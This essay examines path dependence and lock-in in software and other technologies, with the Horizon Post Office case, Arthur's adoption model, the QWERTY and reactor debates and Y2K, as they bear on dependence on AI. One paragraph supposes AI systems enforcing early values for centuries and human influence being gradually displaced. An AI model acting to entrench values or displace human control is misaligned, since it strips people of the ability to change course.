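# Path dependence in society's reliance on AI-controlled software, and its long-run risks

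## What does path dependence mean for a society that runs on software?

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices, sometimes accidental, to shape what people can choose later. Since the 1980s, economists and political scientists have used the idea to explain why keyboards, railway gauges and health care systems persist long after the original reasons for them have gone. The idea also applies to software, and the British Post Office is a well-documented case.

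The Post Office runs its branches on a till and accounting system called Horizon, under a contract it signed with the computer company Fujitsu in July 1999. Faults in Horizon made it look as if money was missing from branch accounts. According to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*, this led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who run the branches. The Post Office says it wants to stop using both Fujitsu and Horizon as soon as it can, but in November 2025 it extended the contract. According to its public notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), the extension costs £41 million and runs to the end of March 2027, and another six to twelve months might follow.

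The notice gives the Post Office's reasons for not changing contractor. Horizon does the work of five systems (financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail), is written in outdated versions of software languages, and has a structure that makes any change difficult. Similar products exist, but none would meet all of the Post Office's needs without a good deal of new development. Changing contractor would also mean moving the data, paying for two operations side by side and risking the loss of know-how. The Post Office had a legal motive to put all this strongly, since it had to show why it could not change contractor to extend the deal in this way. But its earlier attempts to leave also suggest that leaving is difficult. It planned a £200 million in-house replacement and gave it up after setbacks pushed the cost to as much as £2 billion, according to Asian Trader's *Post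 Office renews Fujitsu deal*. Asian Trader also puts the cost of prolonging Horizon at more than £600 million since 2012, when the search for new suppliers began. In June 2026 part of the replacement contract was still unsigned, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026).

Each extension was probably sensible when it was made. With a few months left on the contract and no working alternative, another year of Horizon was better than closing the branches. A series of these decisions, each reasonable given the one before, has kept the Post Office on a system it does not want for more than a quarter of a century.

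### A weak claim and a strong one

In its weak form, path dependence means only that earlier events change which outcomes are later possible or likely. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) borrows the example of a group that has organised 40% of its potential members. The significance of that figure depends on whether it used to be 100% or 10%. History matters in this example, but nothing in it makes the past hard to escape. Past choices may even encourage people to choose something different. In *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, Page (2005) gives the example of an exterminator who wants a method that kills whatever pests the last method missed.

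In the strong sense of path dependence, a process reinforces itself. Each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because turning back keeps getting harder. Pierson reserves the term for such processes because he thinks looser usage has made the subject much less clear. Page disagrees about the cause. He argues that a limited budget or limited space can also make the future depend on the past, because one choice crowds out another, and that a process can reinforce itself without its long-run result depending on the path at all.

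The weak claim gives little reason to worry about AI because it is true of almost everything. The strong claim would give a reason, but it needs evidence in each case that leaving the software gets harder with time. The tenfold rise in the cost of replacing Horizon suggests this, though a badly run project could have caused the same rise.

Switching costs and increasing returns help such a process take hold. A *switching cost* is what a user must spend or give up to move from one technology to another. It need not be money. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) mentions the trouble of closing one bank account and opening another, and the hours spent learning a new software package. *Increasing returns* means that each new adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next. A telephone is more useful when more people have one. A type of computer benefits less directly,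 because more owners attract more people to write programs for it.

*Lock-in* is the state in which switching is so difficult or expensive that people stay with what they have even when something better exists. It can affect a single customer or, as Farrell and Klemperer note in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, an entire market. Economists have formal models of how a small early lead can grow into market-wide lock-in. The two causes of lock-in are switching costs and increasing returns. A determined user can overcome switching costs, which come from that user's own past choices, but increasing returns tie users to what everyone else has chosen, which no single user can change.

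Staying with a locked-in technology is the right decision when the alternative is only slightly better and switching is expensive. Lock-in becomes dangerous when the technology turns out to do harm that nobody foresaw when it was adopted, and by then switching has become more expensive.

### Advising, carrying out and deciding

How much an institution stands to lose also depends on what it has handed over to software. Some software only advises. A satellite navigation system proposes a route, and the driver can ignore it. Other software carries out a decision that a person has already made. For example, a tenant sets up a standing order, and the bank's computers pay the rent every month until the tenant cancels it. A third kind of software makes the decision itself. *On Digital Ubiquity*, a 2025 opinion column in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of lifts in which the passenger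 selects a floor and the system selects the lift. The passenger cannot choose a different floor once inside.

None of these examples requires AI. *AI-controlled software* is software in which an AI model chooses or carries out actions, rather than only advising a person. It can take very little to move from one degree to the next. An email assistant may suggest a reply, send a reply its owner has approved, or answer without asking, and the owner may move between these by changing a setting. At each step the owner needs to know less. A driver needs some idea of the roads to overrule the navigation system, but a lift passenger needs to know nothing about dispatching lifts.

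Software may have more control over decisions in practice than it has on paper. Horizon, the Post Office's software, only kept accounts, and people made every decision to prosecute. But when people accept a figure without checking it, software that formally only informs them has in effect made the decision. An organisation can therefore go from taking software's advice to letting it decide without buying anything new, as its staff stop checking.

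### How far AI has spread

By late 2026, 25.0% of American businesses used AI and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months, according to Census Bureau survey data reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share had risen quickly from 19.8% in early May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The rise exceeded businesses' own predictions by 2.3 percentage points. Use is heaviest in large firms and in computing and publishing, where it exceeds 60%.

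Surveys of workers give higher numbers, because large firms employ many people and because some staff use AI even when their employer has not adopted it. In August 2026, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recorded 53% of US employees using AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily.

These figures measure adoption, which is a poor guide to dependence. The Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. A firm where one clerk used a chatbot to edit a letter can truthfully answer yes, as can a firm that would have to close if its AI stopped working.

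Most use still looks closer to the clerk's. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a national survey from May 2026 in which 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions and that 66% of users relied on it solely to assist with tasks. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. The firms gave these answers in the winter of 2025 to 2026, and AI systems have become considerably more capable since. Later in 2026, frequent users told Gallup that they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

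Averages can also hide small groups who rely heavily on AI. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. Another 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Even these workers may not be dependent on AI, since they may be able to do the same work without it, only more slowly. Adoption rates don't measure dependence, which would require finding out what stops when AI is unavailable, how long it stays stopped and what it would take to restart.

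### Changing suppliers and doing without

The answer also depends on which AI goes away. *Supplier dependence* is reliance on one company's or one country's AI, which another supplier's AI could replace. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read its X-rays, and the company behind the system doubles the price. The hospital can switch to a competitor's system, but it will have to negotiate a contract, connect the new system to its patient records, test it on its own images and retrain the staff, which may take many months and a lot of money.

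Now suppose that the hospital has used such systems for fifteen years. Its radiologists have retired without being replaced, and nearby medical schools no longer train any. Changing vendors won't help if the problem affects AI systems in general, such as a fault that regulators find in all of them. The hospital would need people who can read an X-ray, and there are none to hire. This is *dependence on AI as such*, the inability to do a task at an acceptable cost without any AI system.

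Dependence on a supplier and dependence on AI itself call for different remedies, but people who discuss "AI dependence" often conflate them. Common data formats and a contract with a second vendor do a lot to reduce dependence on a supplier. They don't reduce dependence on AI and may increase it, since a hospital that can change vendors easily has one less reason to keep its radiologists. A rival vendor also makes money by helping a customer leave its current one, and will often pay part of the switching cost to win the business. It is harder to think of a company that would profit from teaching a hospital to manage without AI.

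Horizon shows both layers in an older technology. The Post Office plans to have a different supplier run Horizon while a new system is built, so it expects to stop relying on Fujitsu before it stops relying on the software. The notice covers other contractors and other products, but doesn't mention going back to running thousands of branches on paper.

### Why permanence matters more than size

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but it was not an existential catastrophe because the damage was not permanent. The survivors rebuilt, and their descendants had a future at least as open as before. By contrast, a society could lose its ability to govern itself without a single death, and if it could never regain that ability,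 every later generation would bear the loss.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give those later generations, but there is reason to care about permanence either way. People who can still change course can limit the damage from nearly any mistake, including those they have not yet noticed. Once they can no longer change course, no one can put an upper limit on the damage in advance, even if it starts small.

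Ordinary lock-in falls far short of existential catastrophe. Leaving Horizon is slow and expensive, but it is possible because the Post Office still has other firms to turn to, the authority to end the contract, and managers who want to leave. Each route from lock-in to existential catastrophe would take one of these away. In a *monoculture*, where many users run the same or similar systems and so share the same faults, a single failure might bring down so much at once that no working part of society was left to help rebuild the rest. *Gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, would take away the authority to change course. And AI systems that enforced an early set of rules or values for centuries could leave nobody who wanted anything else, or nobody able to act on that wish.

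## How can a small early lead decide which technology wins?

When a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns, one technology can take over a whole market, and chance can decide which one. Economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives the standard account of how this happens.

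An early version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), opens with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody minds which side of the road to drive on. At first people drive on both sides. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it, and after that a small payment would not persuade individual drivers to switch. Nobody could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences, and a chance event such as a dog running into the road might have decided it.

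### Two technologies and a queue of buyers

In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time to replace a machine that has worn out. They cannot wait, so each buys technology A or technology B on arrival and keeps it. Half the buyers are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. Both types also find a technology more attractive the more people have already bought it, because experience with a technology improves it. An outside observer knows all of this except the order of arrival, which depends on accidents such as whose machine breaks down first. The observer therefore considers the next buyer equally likely to be either type.

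A buyer's payoff has a fixed part and a part that grows with earlier adoptions. Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S-type | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

The fixed parts reflect natural preference, so aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. Each earlier adopter adds r or s. When these numbers are positive, the technologies have increasing returns.

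An S-type abandons its favourite, B, when A pays more:

aS + s × nA > bS + s × nB

Rearranging gives the lead that A needs:

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

The numerator is the strength of the S-types' preference, and the denominator is how much each additional user adds to a technology's appeal. By the same steps, R-types abandon A once B's lead exceeds (aR − bR) / r. Only the difference in user numbers matters, however large the market is.

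Suppose that R-types prefer A and S-types prefer B. Each type values its favourite technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. The critical lead is then (10 − 8) / 0.1 = 20. When A is exactly 20 adopters ahead, an S-type gets the same value from both and, we can assume, still buys B. When A is 21 ahead, an S-type gets 0.1 more from A and buys it. R-types already preferred A, so from then on everyone buys A and its lead keeps growing.

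Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two gamblers with 21 coins each bet one coin at a time on a fair toss until one of them has nothing left. The expected number of tosses is the product of the two stakes, so the market takes 21 × 21 = 441 adopters on average to lock in. About half of such markets lock in within about 330 adopters, while one in ten takes more than 900. If buyers keep coming, one technology eventually takes over, but if only a hundred people ever buy, the chance that either technology reaches a lead of 21 is about 7%.

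A small lead improves a technology's chance of winning well before the lead becomes decisive. When A is x buyers ahead, its chance of winning is (21 + x) / 42. The first purchase raises that chance from 50% to 52%, and a lead of ten raises it to 74%, even if millions of people will eventually use the winner. Stronger increasing returns also shorten the contest. If each adopter adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of 11 decides the winner, and the average number of adopters before that happens falls to 121. This leaves less time to discover flaws in either technology.

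Accidents have this much influence only when the contest is close. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for unequal arrivals, by which A wins about 70% of the time if 51% of arrivals are R-types and more than 98% of the time if 55% are. Attributing A's win to luck would be misleading in the 55% case.

Reversing the result gets harder as the lead grows. At lock-in, a subsidy of a little over 0.1 on B would persuade the next S-type to buy B. After another 1,000 purchases of A, the subsidy would have to exceed 100. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the market towards it at the start. Later, small subsidies do nothing for the losing technology, and very large ones may drive out the winner instead of restoring a balance.

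### When early accidents wash out

None of this happens if earlier purchases don't affect later buyers. In this case, called *constant returns*, r and s are zero, so R-types always buy A and S-types always buy B. The lead still changes at random, but it typically grows more slowly than the market, so an early run of R-types has almost no effect on eventual market shares. After 10,000 purchases, a typical lead is about 100, which gives the leader 50.5% of the market. After a million, it is about 1,000, which gives the leader 50.05%.

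Under *diminishing returns*, each purchase makes a technology less attractive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the best dam sites fill up. If each adopter subtracts 0.1 from a technology's payoff in the worked example, even R-types choose B once A is more than 20 ahead. Under increasing returns a lead of that size locked the market in, but here it leads buyers to move the market back towards an even split. Arthur calls markets with constant or diminishing returns *ergodic*, meaning that different early accidents lead to the same long-run result. Markets with increasing returns are non-ergodic.

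Increasing returns do not always lock a market in. Arthur notes that the benefits of experience may stop growing, and then two technologies can coexist. In the example, if the benefits stopped growing after the twentieth adopter, the bonus could never exceed 2 points, so no lead would outweigh a buyer's natural preference.

### A hazard that no buyer counts

In the worked example, it hardly matters to society which technology wins, because half the buyers prefer one and half prefer the other. It does matter if one of them is dangerous. The following illustration extends the example and is not part of Arthur's paper.

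Suppose each A in use adds a small danger for everyone, whichever technology they own, equivalent to a loss of 0.02 per person. With 1,000 A's in use, each person loses 20, twice what even an enthusiast gets from A apart from its popularity. Buyers who don't know or don't care about the hazard make exactly the same choices as before. The critical lead is still 20 in both directions and each arrival is still a coin toss, so by symmetry the hazardous technology wins half the time. The same holds for a hazard of any size, including one that could kill everybody, as long as buyers ignore it when choosing.

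Selfish buyers who knew about the hazard would do little better. Each would count only the 0.02 of harm they suffer from their own purchase, since the rest of the danger comes from other people's machines. That is just enough to break a tie, so B would lock in at a lead of 20 while A would need 21, and A would still win 49% of the time. Similarly, a company buying software can see the price and what the software does for it, but its own share of a risk to all of society is too small to affect the purchase.

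### Why nobody leaves alone

Arthur's buyers keep their machines for good, and later purchases do nothing for them. With a telephone network or a file format, existing users gain whenever somebody joins and lose whenever somebody leaves. Suppose that 1,000 people have settled on the hazardous technology A, that each gets 0.1 from every other user of the same technology, and that they have now learned about the hazard. Before any cost of switching, each would receive:

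| | R-type | S-type |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays with A | 89.9 | 87.9 |
| This user alone moves to B | −12.0 | −10.0 |
| Everyone moves to B | 107.9 | 109.9 |

If everyone moved, each person would gain at least 18 points, including those who naturally prefer A. But anyone who moves alone loses about 100 points, because they give up the benefit of 999 other users and still suffer almost all of the hazard. If the others stayed, a group of switchers would need more than 850 members for every switcher to be better off. The others would start to follow once about 510 people had moved, but the first 510 have to believe that this will happen.

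Game theorists call such a situation a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Paul David, the economic historian whose 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard made path dependence famous, explains in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000) that people stay with something they would happily give up if everyone else did too, because they lack the information to move together. He adds that avoiding a bad equilibrium is a different problem from escaping one, because the people who need to coordinate beforehand may not know that they have interests in common, and some of them may not exist yet.

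### Three degrees of path dependence

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that the past constrains the present, but doubt that markets often get stuck with technologies worth replacing. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they complain that writers on path dependence establish a mild claim and then draw conclusions that require a much stronger one. They distinguish three claims by how good the outcome is and what people knew at the time.

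*First-degree path dependence* means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Their example is a person who parts their hair on the left one day, for no particular reason, and keeps doing so for life. Arthur's two technologies without the hazard are also an example, since there is little to regret in either result.

In *second-degree path dependence*, the result turns out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. If scientists discover the hazard in A only after everyone has bought it, people may regret the result and find it costly to change. But Liebowitz and Margolis deny that it is inefficient in any meaningful sense, because each buyer made the best choice on the information available.

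*Third-degree path dependence* requires an error that people could have avoided or could still correct. Somebody may have known about the hazard at the start, when there was a workable way to steer buyers to B. Or everyone may know about it now, and a joint move would be worth more than it costs, but it still doesn't happen. The costs include organising the move. If persuading and re-equipping everyone in the example cost 25 points a head, staying with A would not be a third-degree error, because the most anyone could gain is 22. Liebowitz and Margolis take this test, which they call remediability, from the economist Oliver Williamson. They consider third-degree path dependence the only kind that challenges ordinary economics, and they think it is rare.

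### Would somebody profit from fixing it?

Their main argument is that an avoidable error is also a business opportunity, because people who know they would gain from a better technology will pay someone to bring it about.

Liebowitz and Margolis apply this to another of Arthur's examples, in which all buyers are alike. The first buyer gets a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B, although B improves faster with adoption and would overtake A after about thirty adoptions. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next buyer, and B never gets started. They argue that if a technology's value to all its users depends on how many it ends up with, and everyone can see that B will be better in the long run, everyone can choose B from the start. If nobody can foresee that B will be better, the mistake is only second-degree. For the error to be avoidable, someone must know that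 B is better and yet fail to profit from that knowledge.

Arthur told Liebowitz and Margolis in correspondence that he meant each buyer's payoff to depend only on how many people had bought before. The first buyer then gains nothing from B's later success and has no reason to choose B, even with full knowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that in such a world everyone would rather let others go first, so something must get adoption started. In Arthur's model, people have to buy because their old machines wear out. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that an owner can get adoption started. A landowner who expects a district to prosper can offer the first firms cheap leases and recover the money from later tenants. The owner of a patented technology can subsidise early buyers in the same way. The owner of the better technology has more future revenue to draw on, so it can outbid its rival.

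Foresight does not always help, however. Buyers who all expect B to win will choose B, but if they all expect A to win, choosing A is just as rational, because anyone who bought B would be left with an unpopular product. Arthur reports that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse. A buyer can know which technology is better without knowing which one others will pick, so an owner who promotes a technology with subsidies and advertising must also change buyers' expectations about what others will choose.

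*More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) quotes the result of a laboratory experiment by Hossain and Morgan. In sixty rounds of competition between two platforms, the subjects never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a substantial head start. But Bozzo (2009) objects that the experiment did not include increasing returns of the kind that David had in mind. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether markets with such returns get stuck on worse technologies.

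The hostile blog post *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013) quotes a later comment by Arthur on the keyboard dispute. He called the keyboard a rallying point for the larger issue of whether markets can lock in to inferior outcomes at all. His reply keeps that issue open whether or not the keyboard example holds up, but it does not explain why the profit motive would fail. The economist Brad DeLong, quoted in the same post, comes closer to an explanation. He argues that if the sceptics are right that, after more than a century, nobody knows which keyboard layout is best, then markets have failed to produce the knowledge that the sceptics' argument relies on.

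David criticizes the profit argument more directly in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). He calls it circular, since it amounts to saying that markets cannot fail because they would correct any failure. He also points out that what is profitable for one firm, given everyone else's past choices, may differ from what would be best for all of them together. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a technology's survival as proof that it is good enough, but it is less fair to Liebowitz and Margolis's paper, which describes how the correction would work. An owner of B who could get all 1,000 users to move could charge each of them up to 18 points and leave nobody worse off.

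David also objects to how Liebowitz and Margolis define an avoidable error, as one where switching would still leave a surplus after everyone's switching costs were paid. He agrees that rational people would seldom leave such a surplus unclaimed, but says that the definition therefore covers almost no cases and does not count the cost of switching as a loss. Suppose that a joint move to B costs each user 15 points. The users pay, come out a few points ahead, and the market appears to have corrected itself, but they would have kept the 15 points if they had chosen B at the start. David thinks much of what passes for progress is the repair of earlier choices. He cites the $300 billion that he expected the world to spend on the millennium bug, the fault that made old programs misread the year 2000. His fellow economic historian Deirdre McCloskey thought the sum small for a world economy.

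He also notes that Williamson distinguished remedies people can arrange privately from those that need public authority, a distinction Liebowitz and Margolis leave out. This distinction matters a great deal when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose the hazard in A does not harm its 1,000 users but takes 20 points from each of 1,000 bystanders. If half the users are of each type, the R-types would lose 2 points each by moving to B and the S-types would gain 2, so the users as a group would gain nothing and the owner of B would have no surplus to collect from them. The bystanders would gain 20,000 points in total, but each would be just as safe if somebody else paid, so each has a reason not to contribute. Bystanders who are not yet born cannot pay at all.

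Liebowitz and Margolis do mention unborn parties and failures of coordination among the possible causes of a lasting error. Their case is strongest where a technology has an owner and the people it harms are the owner's potential customers. In a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) similarly limit their verdict to private markets, where they find no empirical support for claims of lock-in to inferior technologies. They add that less is known outside those markets. A danger to society at large mostly falls outside the conditions in which their remedy works.

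### What an argument about catastrophe needs

Much of the dispute is about whether markets make avoidable mistakes, which is called third-degree path dependence. An argument about catastrophic risk does not depend on the answer, because a mistake that nobody could have foreseen can still be irreversible and just as harmful. Liebowitz and Margolis may be right that such a mistake does not count against the market, but a reasonable decision could still have a catastrophic result.

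People can know that a new technology probably has faults without knowing what they are. If two technologies look equally good and one will be much easier to abandon, a sensible buyer has a reason to prefer that one. Ignoring the difference would be an avoidable error, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular fault that later appears. This consideration doesn't arise in Arthur's model, because each buyer chooses once and cannot go back.

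Avoidable errors could also lead to catastrophe. People might fully understand the hazard and still fail to act together, like the 1,000 users who each wait for the others. They would then need a way to coordinate, whereas people facing an unforeseen hazard would need to be able to change course after learning something new.

Neither kind of mistake has to be permanent. Lock-in lasts forever in Arthur's model only because A and B are the only choices, and in real markets something new usually comes along. David thinks of lock-in as a valley that a system cannot climb out of unaided, but he accepts that an outside shock can remove the valley. In the United States, microwave transmission in the 1950s undermined the regulation that had protected the established telephone system, which led to the break-up of AT&T about three decades later. Lock-in could end in an existential catastrophe only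 if the harm came before any such replacement, or if people lost the ability to develop or adopt one.

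## What do past cases of technological lock-in show?

We cannot determine from models how long it takes to replace a locked-in technology, but history gives some idea. Five common examples are the QWERTY keyboard, the light-water nuclear reactor, the two-digit year in computer programs, the internet's original addresses, and the public-key cryptography that protects data online. For each, we can ask whether the early choice could easily have gone another way, whether the result was worse than an available alternative, and what it took to replace the technology.

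In his 1999 reply to the sceptics, David counts an early choice as a historical accident when the reasons for it, however good, had nothing to do with the consequences that matter to us now. A navy that picks a reactor because it suits a submarine has a good reason, but that reason is unrelated to the safety of a power station near a city.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known account of lock-in is David's (1985) *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, spent six years improving a typewriter whose typebars, the arms that strike the paper, jammed when a typist hit keys in quick succession. He rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce jamming. The gun maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished what became the QWERTY layout. QWERTY's lead was small at first. According to David, there were not many more than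 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers soon had designs that avoided this kind of jamming by doing without typebars. Some of these machines used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

David traces QWERTY's victory to touch typing. It arrived in the late 1880s, and its pioneers adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted the machines that most typists could use. Few employers would pay to retrain a typist who might then leave for another firm. Meanwhile, better engineering had made it cheap for manufacturers to change their keyboards. Because changing the machines had become easier than retraining typists, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option between 1895 and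 1905. In David's view, the industry had standardised too early "on the wrong system".

David called QWERTY the wrong system, relying on wartime US Navy trials of a layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had designed in the 1930s. The Navy reported that faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. Their 1996 article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, describes their long search for the Navy report, which the big public libraries did not have. They finally found a copy at Dvorak International.

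The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, had further training on QWERTY and gained 28%. The two gains are not comparable because the Navy measured them differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but used the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group because three of its typists had scored zero at the start. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half, so without it the gain would have been roughly 50%. Averaging is arguably better when people score zero on a first test, but the Navy needed to do it for both groups. It is also unclear how the Navy chose the typists for each group. Dvorak, who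 owned the patent and was serving as a naval officer, apparently ran the trial himself.

A later government trial contradicted the Navy's results. In the mid-1950s Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, retrained ten government typists on Dvorak's layout. They needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. Two studies in the 1970s came closer to Strong's results than to the Navy's. After about 100 hours of retraining, typists in one study were 2.6% faster than they had been on QWERTY, and those in the other were still slightly slower.

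All of these trials retrained people who already typed on QWERTY. They are good evidence that an office in the 1950s had little reason to switch, but weaker evidence about what would have suited beginners in 1890, when hardly anyone had learned to type. Still, nobody has shown that QWERTY was much worse than its rivals. Studies of hand and finger movements, which do not depend on what people learned first, put the difference at a few percentage points.

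Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports of many typing contests, with fast typists on several machines. Popular histories credit QWERTY's success to just one, won in Cincinnati in 1888 by Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which did not have a QWERTY keyboard. In their Reason article, Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that QWERTY faced real competition and that its rivals could not surpass it. But if other keyboards were about as fast, speed doesn't explain why QWERTY won. When competitors are this close, accidents can decide the winner, as in Arthur's model, but choosing the wrong one does little harm.

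Switching from QWERTY to another keyboard layout has long been cheap. In the 1930s, resoldering a typewriter to a different layout cost $5, and computer users can now change layouts in the settings. The main obstacle is the hundred hours or so of retraining. MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard* explains that this and the thought of changing the layout on every machine they might use deter most people. If the gains were large, more people would presumably have switched.

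### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a more serious case, because the early choice of reactor may have locked in a hazard. Most power reactors today are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Engineers in the 1950s had other options, including reactors cooled by gas, liquid sodium or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

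Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to their early adoption and development by the US Navy. The Navy wanted a compact engine for submarines, and the *Nautilus*, with a light-water reactor, first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it gave the job to the same naval group, which adapted a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices, taking losses to build a market. These subsidies went to the technology that was already ahead, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis expect such subsidies to favour the better one.

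After any reactor shuts down, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7% of full power. That heat is fairly easy to remove from a submarine's small reactor. A large power station has dozens of times the output, and its fuel can melt if the cooling fails, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that path dependence kept the industry from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents, because American politics, industrial interests and accumulated know-how had made light water reactors the standard.

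It is less clear that a safer reactor was available. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Report Finds That ‘Advanced’ Nuclear Reactor Designs Are No Better* (2021) presents a study that found the three main alternatives (sodium-cooled, high-temperature gas-cooled and molten-salt reactors) no better than light-water reactors and in some respects significantly worse. The organisation has long criticised the nuclear industry's safety record, so it had no obvious motive to favour light-water reactors.

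But by 2021, light-water reactors had more than sixty years of investment and operating experience behind them, while their rivals had very little. Under increasing returns, a design that could have become safer may never get the testing needed to show it. David argues more generally that nobody can measure how much a society has lost by taking one path without simulating a history that never happened, and he asks why only those who suspect a large loss should have to prove their case. It therefore remains unclear whether a different early choice would have made reactors safer. Liquid sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, so choosing sodium-cooled reactors might only have locked in a different hazard.

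Some countries have changed reactor designs. France gave up its own gas-cooled reactors for American light-water technology in 1969, and Britain opened its first light-water power station, Sizewell B, in 1995. Both were adopting the majority design and could draw on other countries' experience with it. Moving away from that design is harder. In 2020 the US Department of Energy awarded TerraPower and X-energy $80 million each for reactors that it said would be running in seven years, as Insurance Journal's *Scientists Say Advanced Nuclear Reactors Not Safer Than Conventional Plants* (2021) reported. Both companies have since moved their dates to 2030 or later, and the Union of Concerned Scientists expects reliable commercial operation to take decades.

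Germany gave up nuclear power altogether. It could close its last reactors in 2023 because it had other ways to generate electricity. A country without a better reactor can still remove the hazard if it has kept alternatives to nuclear power.

### Two-digit years

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s commonly stored only the last two digits of a year, so that 65 meant 1965. Data often came on punched cards with 80 columns, and leaving out the "19" freed two columns for every date. Storage was expensive, and most programmers expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000. Programmers in many places made the same choice for the same reasons, so it is hard to call it an accident. They could always have used four digits, but two were better for a program that would run for ten years.

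The programmers underestimated how long their work would last. New programs had to read old files, so they used the same date format. Banks and governments kept adding to decades-old systems, many written in the business language COBOL. In January 2000, an unrepaired program that subtracted one two-digit year from another would calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as minus 60.

Programmers had two main ways to repair a program. *Expansion* meant storing all four digits of the year, which required changing every file and every program that read it. *Windowing* changed only how programs interpreted the existing data. For example, a program might treat 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Windowing was quicker and cheaper because repaired and unrepaired systems could go on sharing files, but it only postponed the problem. Some programs used windows that ended in 2019,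 and a few of them failed on 1 January 2020.

The US Department of Commerce estimated in 1999 that Y2K repairs would cost the United States about $100 billion. David's worldwide figure of $300 billion roughly equalled all foreign direct investment in emerging markets over the previous decade. These figures probably overstate the cost of escaping lock-in, because many organisations also replaced old computers that were due for replacement soon anyway.

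Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were worth the money. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less and also had few failures. If most faults were harmless or easy to mend, organisations could have waited to see what broke. People who worked on the repairs reply that their work prevented failures, and that countries which started late could install software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. Some faults did get through, including one in a Sheffield hospital laboratory computer that miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

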